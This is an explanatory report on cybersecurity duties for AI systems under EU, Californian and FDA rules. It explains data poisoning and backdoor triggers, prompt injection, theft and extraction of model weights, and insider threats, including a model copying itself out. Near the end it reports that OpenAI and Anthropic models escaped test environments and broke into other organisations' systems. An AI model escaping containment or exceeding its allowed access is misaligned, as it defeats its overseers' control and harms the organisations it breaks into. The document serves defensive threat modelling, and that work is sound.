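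An integrator that builds a high-risk system on a bought-in model and sells it under its own name is a provider from the start. Under Article 25, an integrator that began as a deployer or reseller also becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk afterwards
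- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

Companies can easily give an AI system a high-risk purpose without noticing. A recruitment agency does this if it buys a general-purpose chatbot for writing letters and then sets it up to rank applicants. The agency must then meet Article 15 for a model it did not train and cannot inspect. The original provider must normally supply information and technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The agency should therefore check the original provider's terms before changing the chatbot's purpose, because otherwise it could take on all of a provider's duties with no right to the original provider's help.

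These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems in listed fields, including employment and education, must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk systems embedded in products under EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so some older systems may run for years without the analysis.

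### The sequence in the draft standard

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI systems. The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (May 2026). It covers only AI-specific risks and leaves servers, networks and ordinary software to existing standards. Providers use the results of applying it in their overall risk management, so they do not need to set up a separate process.

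The draft's main clauses form a sequence, which the steps below apply to a hypothetical company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The company downloaded an open language model and fine-tuned it on 50,000 past applications, each labeled with a client's decision to hire or reject. It retrains the model every quarter on its clients' new decisions.

1. Circumstances and assets. The company describes where and how clients use the tool and lists what it must protect: the applications, the decisions, the downloaded model, its own trained version and the channel through which clients send decisions. CEN-CENELEC includes an annex of AI-specific assets, which is a binding part of the draft. The company also notes that any business can open an account online.
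2. Vulnerabilities. The company retrains on clients' decisions without checking who sent them. It also does not know what data the downloaded model learned from.
3. Threats. Someone could open an account as a fake employer, submit weak applications that all contain an unusual phrase, and mark each one "hire". The model might learn to favour the phrase, which the attacker could then sell to job seekers. A stranger could also have poisoned the downloaded model's original training data, or uploaded a tampered copy of the model.
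4. Relevant risks. The company estimates how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do, including to applicants who lose a job to someone with the phrase. It then decides which risks it can accept.
5. Measures. It chooses measures for each risk it does not accept.
6. Tests. It plants its own poisoned records in a trial copy of the data and sees whether its checks find them. The draft has separate clauses on poisoning, adversarial, confidentiality and red-team tests, on acceptance criteria, and on the points in the life cycle that trigger testing.
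7. Documentation. It records every earlier step and writes instructions for use, so that clients know what they have to do themselves.

The CEN-CENELEC draft places vulnerabilities before threats, whereas STRIDE begins with what an attacker might do. A team that starts from known weaknesses may overlook an attack that exploits a feature working as intended, such as the feedback channel in the example. Clauses in the draft link threats and vulnerabilities in both directions, which should help if a team goes back and forth between the two lists.

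The chapter on measures in CEN-CENELEC's draft has a section for each of the five groups of attack, and each section covers the same five kinds of measure. The resulting 25 combinations give much more concrete guidance than ETSI's three examples. A further section covers generative models in only about a page. The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, although Article 15(5) mentions neither. Both fit the draft's broad definition of model evasion, an attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. They do not fit its definition of an adversarial example, which involves a small change to a normal input. A provider of a language-model system should give prompt injection its own entry in the threat analysis, because the usual tests with slightly altered inputs will miss it.

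The draft is also supposed to give assessors objective criteria for deciding whether a measure works well enough, which ETSI's text lacks. However, a provider may use an alternative to a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" if it justifies the choice in its documentation. For newer models with few mature defences, an assessor may spend more time judging these justifications than applying the criteria.

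### How data poisoning works

A poisoning attack takes effect when the developer trains the model, which may be months after the attacker planted the data. Some attackers want to make the model worse at everything. Others want a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as the fake employer's phrase. A backdoor is harder to find because the model performs normally in any test without the trigger.

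In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model itself, for instance by editing its parameters and publishing the result under a familiar name. A checksum exposes a tampered copy, but not a model that its original developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, so model poisoning and data poisoning need separate entries in the register.

CEN-CENELEC extends the term "data poisoning" to cover material that a system retrieves while in use. If an attacker adds a false document to a company's knowledge base, the model may repeat the falsehood without being retrained. If the document contains instructions for the model, the attack is also an indirect prompt injection. Deleting the document removes it from future searches, whereas a model already trained on a poisoned record doesn't change when that record is deleted.

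### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 study by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They tested whether an attacker had to control some percentage of the training data, as analysts used to assume. Under that assumption, a larger dataset would be safer because the attacker would need more documents.

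The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They usually used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) of training data per parameter, so larger models received more data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in a prompt. The researchers repeated each set-up with different random seeds and trained some of the smaller models on half or twice the usual amount of data, for a total of 72 models.

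The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The table uses a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter to show how far this result departs from the old assumption.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
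| Documents needed if a fixed percentage mattered | 250 | about 5,400 |
| Documents sufficient in the study | 250 | 250 |
| Poisoned share of the data | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

The researchers also poisoned data used to train existing models further, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. This experiment is closer to the ranking company's situation, because the company adapts a model but doesn't build one.

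An analyst who scored the poisoning of a large model as very unlikely, because they thought nobody could control enough of the internet, should now raise that score. Almost anyone can write 250 web pages. Getting them into a particular dataset is harder, but Carlini and colleagues had already shown in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that this could be cheap. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the researchers calculated that for $60 an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in one such dataset.

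The score should not go straight to the maximum, though. Gibberish is fairly harmless and easy to notice. The models trained from scratch were also small by current standards, and the study does not show whether 250 documents could plant a subtler behaviour in a much larger one. Developers usually train a model further before release, which may weaken a backdoor. The ranking company cannot rely on any of these obstacles in its feedback channel, where the attacker directly supplies both the applications and the decisions.

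### Choosing data controls

The study also affects which checks are worth doing. Suppose a developer reads a random sample of its training documents. The formula for repeated attacks, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also gives the chance that the sample includes a poisoned document, where *p* is the poisoned share and *n* is the sample size. A dataset of 260 billion tokens might hold 260 million documents. If 250 were poisoned, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of including any. In the ranking company's 50,000 records, 250 poisoned ones would make up 0.5%, and a sample of 1,000 would almost certainly include at least one. Random review is therefore a sensible control for the company, although the reviewer still has to recognise a poisoned record. It is close to useless for the developer of the original model.

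Percentage limits have a similar weakness. A rule that no website may supply more than 0.1% of 260 million documents still allows each site 260,000 documents, about a thousand times what the attacker needed. A limit on the number of records per source is safer. The table applies the draft's five kinds of measures to the fake employer.

| Kind of measure | Purpose | What the ranking company does |
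|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep poisoned data out | Checks that each client is a real business and uses at most 20 decisions from any new client |
| Detect | Notice an attempted or successful attack | Searches for rare phrases that nearly always accompany "hire" |
| Respond | Stop an attack in progress | Suspends the account and postpones retraining |
| Resolve | Remove the effects | Deletes the records and retrains from the last clean copy |
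| Control | Limit the consequences over time | Has recruiters read some low-ranked applications and compare them with the ranking |

With the limit of 20, an attacker who needed 250 records would have to get 13 fake businesses past the check. In the last row, "control" has CEN-CENELEC's narrow meaning of a measure that contains an attack's consequences. That measure is the only one in the table that still helps if the downloaded model came with an undiscovered backdoor.

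### After the public enquiry

National standards bodies collected comments on prEN 18282 in the early summer of 2026. The German enquiry ran until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft's catalogue entry gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date. By 21 October 2026, only one AI Act standard, on quality management, had been published as a harmonised standard, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and the rest were still in development.

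The first edition may not reflect the comments. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (CEN-CENELEC, 2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards, under which the two bodies skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leave comments for the next version. If they do this for prEN 18282, a June 2026 comment about a missing attack will have to wait for the second edition.

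A published standard has legal effect under the Act only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that conforms to the standard is then presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the quality management standard has been cited, but its presumption covers Article 17, not Article 15. That standard took roughly a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be cited in mid-2027, about six months before the first high-risk duties apply. Providers that wait for it would have little time to change a design, and the duties will apply even if the standard is late again.

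The related draft on risk management is further behind. Its German enquiry was open until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). A provider therefore has to prepare its security analysis before it knows the final form of the risk management process that will use the results. Outsiders have also found the drafting hard to follow, and on 27 November the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make it more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

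### The Cyber Resilience Act

Some high-risk AI systems also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for hardware and software products. It requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and use the results at every stage from planning to maintenance. The assessment must consider the product's intended purpose, foreseeable use and operating environment, and the assets to be protected. Manufacturers must document it and keep it up to date during the support period. These rules require threat analysis more explicitly than anything in Article 15 of the AI Act.

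Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities do too, and the EU declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The manufacturer of a camera that identifies people could therefore do one cybersecurity assessment for both laws. The assessment would still have to cover data poisoning and evasion to demonstrate that level of protection. Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness remain separate.

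The route is open only for products under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers cloud services that support a product's functions, such as the remote management of a smart lock, but generally not services that customers use only through a website. If the ranking company sells its tool as such a website service, it has to show compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act directly.

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* says the standard appeared on 18 November 2026 and sets out general principles for a wide range of products. A camera manufacturer can use the standard to organise its assessment, but will need AI-specific sources to list the attacks.

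### Attackers who are not unauthorised third parties

Article 15(5) and prEN 18282 both focus on unauthorised third parties, but several plausible attackers do not clearly fit that category. The fake employer, for example, has a valid account and permission to submit decisions. That permission is most sensibly read as covering only honest decisions, which would make a deliberate attempt to manipulate the model unauthorised. However, a provider that wanted to list fewer threats in its register could argue that the employer is authorised.

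The phrase "unauthorised third parties" is harder to apply to an employee. An engineer at the ranking company who adds a backdoor is not a third party, and may need only the permissions the job requires. A client that manipulates the tool to hide its own discrimination against older applicants is a customer rather than an outside attacker. The phrase also does not cover a model that acts against its operator's instructions without any outsider's involvement.

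Other rules cover part of this gap. Conventional security standards deal with employees' access, and Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. CEN-CENELEC also asks providers to consider foreseeable misuse, and its definition of an attack does not depend on who carries it out. A provider can avoid the legal question by listing threat actors by their access. The ranking company would consider what anyone who can change the training data could do, whether a client, an engineer or an intruder. Requiring two people to approve each new training set would then protect against all three.

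## The EU code for general-purpose models: deciding which attackers to stop

Article 15 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The language model underneath may fall under Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. Whether protection is adequate depends on the attacker, since a locked server room stops a burglar but not an engineer with a key. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, developers have to write down which attackers they intend to withstand.

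The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its security rules in a chapter on safety and security, which applies only to models with systemic risk. These are roughly models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The AI Act presumes systemic risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and warned that the threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

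The code uses the term "threat modelling" only for cybersecurity and "systemic risk modelling" for the study of how a model could cause large-scale harm. A developer needs risk modelling to see how much damage a thief could do with the model, and threat modelling to see how the thief could get it.

### The Security Goal

Measure 6.1 of the Code requires a developer to define a Security Goal that specifies the threat actors its controls are meant to stop. The goal has to include at least these:

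- Non-state external threats. These are operations comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company.
- Insider threats. These are people, AI models or AI systems that have access to sensitive resources and act against the company, such as a disgruntled researcher or an industrial spy who got a job there. The definition also covers accidental leaks and a model that copies itself out of the company's systems.
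- Other threat actors that the developer expects, given what its models can do now and what it expects them to do later.

The definition of insiders closes a gap in Article 15(5), which refers only to "unauthorised third parties". The figures for outside attackers are unusually useful because a company can hire ten specialists for a few months and see whether they get in. The last item is much vaguer. Samwald and colleagues do not mention states there, so a developer has to decide whether it expects an intelligence service to attack. If it does, it can hardly leave that service out of its goal.

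The reference to future capabilities matters because building security often takes longer than training a model. A developer that waits for test results before choosing a stronger security goal may have to protect a dangerous model for months with controls meant for a harmless one.

### Why attackers want the weights

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training produces. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying its weights costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A thief still needs expensive chips to run the model, but far fewer than the developer needed to train it.

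Theft of a model's weights also removes most of the developer's other controls. A company that offers a model over the internet can filter requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can run the model without these controls, and can train it further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot recall or repair the copy. Developers should therefore score weight theft in a threat register by the worst use of the model without safeguards, which may be much worse than anything customers can do with it.

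*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 kinds of attack that could be used to steal a model's weights. Attackers can steal an employee's login, exploit a software flaw, enter a data centre, tamper with equipment before delivery, or bribe or threaten someone who has access. These routes are alternative branches of an attack tree, so better encryption of stored weights achieves little if an engineer can open the file and copy it.

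### From the goal to the controls

Measure 6.2 of the Code requires developers to implement controls that meet the goal, including those in an appendix. Each entry in the appendix pairs an objective with a measure. A developer may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

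Under the appendix, the developer keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy of the weights. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only for legitimate use, into temporary memory. Where appropriate, it runs the model using confidential computing, which processes the weights in a protected part of a chip that other software on the machine cannot read. At least every six months, it reviews which people and programs may access the weights.

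Another control limits how fast data can leave. A thief could copy the one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give a security team a fair chance of noticing. The limit suits a research cluster better than servers that answer millions of customers, because those servers have to send out a lot of data anyway.

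Stopping insiders requires different controls, since they have already passed the login checks. Samwald and colleagues list background checks for anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, training in how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and periodic tests of employees' integrity. They also list running models in isolated environments, called sandboxes, to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to outside systems. Developers should also check training data for signs of tampering, because an insider who cannot steal the model may still be able to sabotage it by poisoning the data.

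Developers test their defenses with frequent red teaming, independent reviews where they lack the expertise themselves, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. These tests should cover the attackers specified in the Security Goal. For example, a red team that starts outside the network does not test the defenses against a disgruntled researcher who already has access.

### The exemption for weaker models

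A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one that is already free. The commitment also ends when the developer publishes the model's weights or securely deletes them.

The comparison is difficult because a model may be worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding software flaws, and Samwald and colleagues do not explain how to weigh one capability against another. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if the open model were at least as good in every dangerous field. The exemption also depends on what other companies release, because each stronger open model can free more closed models from the commitment. It suits theft better than sabotage, since a bank that uses a mediocre model still suffers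 if an intruder alters the weights. The bank should therefore ask about security even when its supplier is exempt.

### Extraction is a different threat

In model extraction, an attacker uses a model's answers to train another model or to calculate some of the original's parameters, without needing to break in. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used the second method to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. That is only one layer among many, and OpenAI and Google later changed their services to make the attack harder.

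| | Theft of weights | Model extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | The stored or running weights | Permission to send queries |
| What the attacker gets | An exact copy | An imitation, or a few of the parameters |
| Capabilities the developer never released | Included | Mostly missing |
| Main controls | Encryption, access limits, slow outgoing connections | Identity checks, query limits, less detailed answers |

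The Code's security commitment covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. A customer who breaks the terms of service by using the model's answers to train a rival does not clearly fall under any of these. This kind of extraction should therefore have its own entry in the threat register, or the team may assume that encryption prevents it.

### RAND's attacker classes

The Code's figures for outside attackers closely match a class in the RAND report, which ranks attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation. An amateur has a few days and $1,000, and a lone professional has several weeks and $10,000. The next class includes insiders and criminal groups of about ten people with $1 million. An ordinary operation by a leading state agency involves about 100 people, a year and $10 million. A top-priority operation by the most capable states involves 1,000 people,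 several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND pairs each of these five classes with a security level. A system at level 3, for instance, can probably stop attackers of class 3. The table compares controls from the Code for class 3 with measures that RAND recommends working towards for the strongest class.

| | Class 3: criminal group | Class 5: top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Major attack infrastructure, no access to the company | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |
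| Network | Strong login checks and restricted access | A completely isolated network for all work with the weights |
| Outgoing data | Rate limits on interfaces to the weights | Physical limits on the capacity of the connection |
| Hardware | Commercial chips with protected areas | Purpose-built devices that hold the weights and only answer queries |
| Who can achieve it | A well-funded company | Nobody at present, according to RAND |

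The limits a developer needs depend on the attacker's means. A criminal group that breaks into a network usually has to work with the login systems and software it finds there. Rate limits enforced by software may be enough if the group does not gain control of that software. A state might already control the software or have altered the equipment before delivery, so the developer needs a limit that no software can lift.

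Developers who sign the Code must describe their Security Goal and controls to the AI Office in a Model Report, and explain how far the controls align with relevant standards or guidance. Samwald and colleagues name the RAND report as an example, but do not require any particular RAND level. These explanations give the AI Office a way to compare companies.

### What developers publish

Anthropic published one of the clearest lists of attackers in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in May 2025, when the company activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic aimed to stop hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, a few non-state groups with comparable resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have lasting access to the systems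 that process weights or can request more access. Its controls included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting outgoing data.

The exclusion of sophisticated insiders is hard to reconcile with the Code, which appeared two months later. The drafters' examples of insiders include senior researchers. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its Security Goal now has to cover such insiders, although its controls may still fail to stop a sophisticated one.

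Google DeepMind bases its security recommendations on a model's capabilities. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends security in line with RAND's level 2 for a model that gives significant help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, level 3 for one that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, so Google's actual security may be higher. Still, the target for weapons is surprisingly low, because level 2 is meant to stop a lone professional, while the Code requires security against at least a team of ten.

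An integrator can use these documents to ask better questions, but it won't learn everything from them. Developers send the full Model Report to the AI Office and publish a summary only where it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A hospital that rents a model may have to request the Security Goal during contract negotiations. If an integrator keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers, an attacker could also steal them from there.

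### Can a company be asked to stop a state?

Companies have a good reason to exclude the strongest states from the attackers they plan to stop. RAND considers level 5 impossible at present and expects that companies will need help from national security agencies to reach it. A company cannot run its own foreign intelligence service, and it has limited means of finding out whether an employee works for one. Even the US National Security Agency failed to protect its hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017.

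Another objection is that isolating a network is expensive and slows work. Researchers lose easy access to the internet, outside software and remote work, and every answer to a customer has to cross a guarded boundary. The lost research time may well cost more than the equipment. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the first version of its framework, in 2024, that stronger security may slow innovation and reduce access to AI. A company that accepts the expense and delay alone may fall behind a less careful competitor, and a thief can then steal a similar model from that competitor.

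But theft by a state is no less harmful because it is hard to stop. States have strong reasons to want a stolen model and the money to run it at scale. The Code's security commitment is meant to keep the systemic risk from theft acceptable, and a developer can't achieve this just by excluding the most dangerous attackers from its security goal. If a state's possession of the weights would be unacceptable, the developer has to address the risk another way, such as by getting government help or not training the model yet.

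RAND's fourth class of attacker, an operation with 100 people and $10 million, is a more realistic subject of dispute. Many governments could mount such an operation, and a company that spends billions on data centres will struggle to argue that it cannot afford a serious defence. A developer that does not defend against this class should record the residual risk and show the record to a regulator, because other people would bear much of the harm.

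### What signing changes

The Code is voluntary, but compliance with Article 55 of the AI Act is mandatory. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, and the Commission then concentrates on whether they follow the Code. A developer that does not sign has to show compliance in another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and may receive more requests for information. Samwald and colleagues state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but they remain bound by the Act.

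The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported that Meta had announced its refusal to sign before the first signatures became public.

The Commission expected the security commitment to take time. It promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented every measure as acting in good faith. It set no end date for this leniency, but a year after publication, the Code's newness alone would not be enough to justify a developer's failure to implement a measure.

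### Requests for information since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their availability in the EU and impose fines up to the same maximum as for high-risk systems (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people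 or AI from stealing a model, which is close to the question a Security Goal answers. More than 30 other requests concerned copyright.

Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. In October she confirmed to the German news agency dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

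The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents IA*. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

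Any proceedings may depend on whether the Act covers a model that the company is still testing, because the Act has exemptions for research. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about this. The answer also matters for weight theft, because a developer's newest model is often its most valuable target before release. The Code's security commitment applies throughout development, but if the research exemptions covered the period before release, the Commission would have little power over security when a theft could do the most damage.

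An integrator that builds a general-purpose model into its own system may complain to the AI Office that the model's developer has broken the Act. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint could lead to a formal request for information.

### California's SB 53

California requires developers to publish how they secure model weights, but lets them choose which attackers to defend against. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties.

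That wording covers both insiders and outsiders but sets no minimum strength for either, so a company could comply by describing defences against amateurs, as long as it did what it described. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises modest. Publication gives them a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and competitors can see a weak promise, although companies may remove details to protect their security or trade secrets.

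The two regimes also have different rules for reporting stolen weights. Signatories to the EU Code must report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days. In California, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, and the developer then normally has 15 days to report it.

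## Medical devices: a threat model the US regulator reads

California lets a developer choose which attackers to defend against. Makers of medical devices have less freedom, because many devices need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they can be sold, and the agency considers cybersecurity when it decides. It may refuse permission if the manufacturer has not analysed the threats to a device.

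### The law and the guidance

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it has applied to new submissions since 29 March 2023. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets this definition broadly in its guidance on what to submit, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which counts a USB port as an ability to connect even if only service technicians use it.

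The law does not mention threat modelling. The table separates what it requires from what the guidance recommends.

| | Section 524B requires | The guidance recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure | A threat model of the whole system, with reasons for the method chosen |
| Software inventory | A list of components, including commercial and open-source ones | A machine-readable list, with the support status and end-of-support date of each component |
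| Weaknesses found after release | A plan to find and address them, regular patches, and urgent patches for critical flaws | Named staff, timelines and periodic security tests |
| Tests before release | No specific test | Tests of each control, malformed inputs and penetration tests |

A manufacturer may use another approach if it satisfies the law, but it still has to convince the reviewer. Under the common 510(k) route, it has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed to counter a newly identified threat. The agency may ask for more data, and if the response is inadequate, it would probably find the device not equivalent, so the company could not sell it by that route. No rule requires a threat model by name, but a company without one will struggle to answer the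 reviewer's questions.

These duties fall on whoever submits the application. A company that builds a licensed AI model into its scanner is the model's integrator, but it is responsible for the whole device. The hospital has no duties under section 524B, even though it runs the network the device depends on.

### What the reviewer should receive

The threat model should cover the device and everything it connects to, from hospital networks to the servers that deliver updates. It should also state its assumptions. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, drop and replay the data on it. A manufacturer that accepts this assumption cannot dismiss a threat by citing the hospital's firewall.

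The assumption is realistic. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (*CT-GAN*, 2019) hid a small device in its radiology network and intercepted CT scans. In a separate experiment, they used AI to add tumours to scans or remove them, and the changes nearly always deceived radiologists who did not know about the tampering.

The submission also includes diagrams with explanatory text, called architecture views. The guidance recommends at least four kinds:

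- The global system view shows the device and all its internal and external connections.
- The multi-patient harm view explains how the system resists an attack on many devices at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward.
- The updatability and patchability view follows a software update from the manufacturer's server to the device, including any equipment the manufacturer does not control.
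- Security use case views cover each function through which an attack could affect safety or effectiveness, in states such as start-up, standby and treatment.

A separate risk assessment scores each threat before and after the manufacturer adds controls, and states which scores are acceptable. The FDA also expects the threat model, risk assessment, software inventory and tests to be traceable to one another, which ETSI's Principle 3 does not require. A reviewer should be able to pick any threat, find the control that addresses it, and read the result of a test showing that the control works, so that missing controls or tests are easy to spot.

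The manufacturer should say who ran the tests and how independent the testers were from the designers, and should provide outside testers' original reports. If it postpones a fix, it should say when the fix will arrive and whether devices sold in the meantime will get it. It may transfer a risk to the hospital or the patient, but only after assessing the risk and explaining it to them. The guidance also suggests including the tasks this creates for users in usability tests, because a patient at home may struggle to follow an instruction to configure a firewall.

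### Why exploitability replaces probability

The FDA considers it impossible to quantify the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, because a new device has no history of attacks and a single published tool can make a rare attack common. Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick by testing a thousand valves, but they cannot estimate the likelihood of an attack this way. The FDA instead asks how easily someone could exploit a weakness, including a minor fault that seldom appears by chance.

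The agency adapted its definition of exploitability from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method for rating software flaws. Manufacturers can use other methods, but the formula in CVSS version 3.1 shows what such a rating measures:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × complexity × privileges × user involvement

Each factor is larger when the attack is easier. For example, the factor for the attack route is 0.85 for an attack over the internet, 0.62 for one from a neighbouring network and 0.2 for one that requires touching the device. The highest possible result is about 3.9.

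None of these factors depends on how many attacks have happened, so the rating does not predict how many patients an attack will harm, and a manufacturer cannot directly compare it with a valve's failure rate. The FDA asks manufacturers to explain how they carry security risks into the safety assessment but lets them choose the method.

The rating gets worse over time because a device may stay in use for many years while attackers' tools improve. A flaw that a penetration tester could exploit before release will probably be easier to exploit later. The guidance recommends either assuming the worst case or justifying a lower rating for the device's whole life. Manufacturers should design out any flaw in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting.

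### The draft on AI-enabled devices

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) lists seven threats that an attacker might pose to an AI component: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Overfitting, bias and drift usually arise by accident, but the draft covers attackers who cause or exploit them. Membership inference is not listed separately and fits best under data leakage.

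The draft is marked as not for implementation, and no final version had appeared by early October 2026. The FDA put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027.

Manufacturers gain little by waiting, because the FDA's cybersecurity guidance already applies to devices containing AI. A threat model is supposed to cover every element of the system, so it should include the AI model that makes the diagnosis.

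### Two threats to an X-ray reader

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and moves suspected cases to the top of the radiologist's queue. The software runs on a server in the hospital. The company also has a website where registered clinicians can upload an X-ray and see the model's score, from 0 to 1. It adapted the model using X-rays of 1,000 patients from an HIV clinic, because some HIV-related lung infections can collapse a lung.

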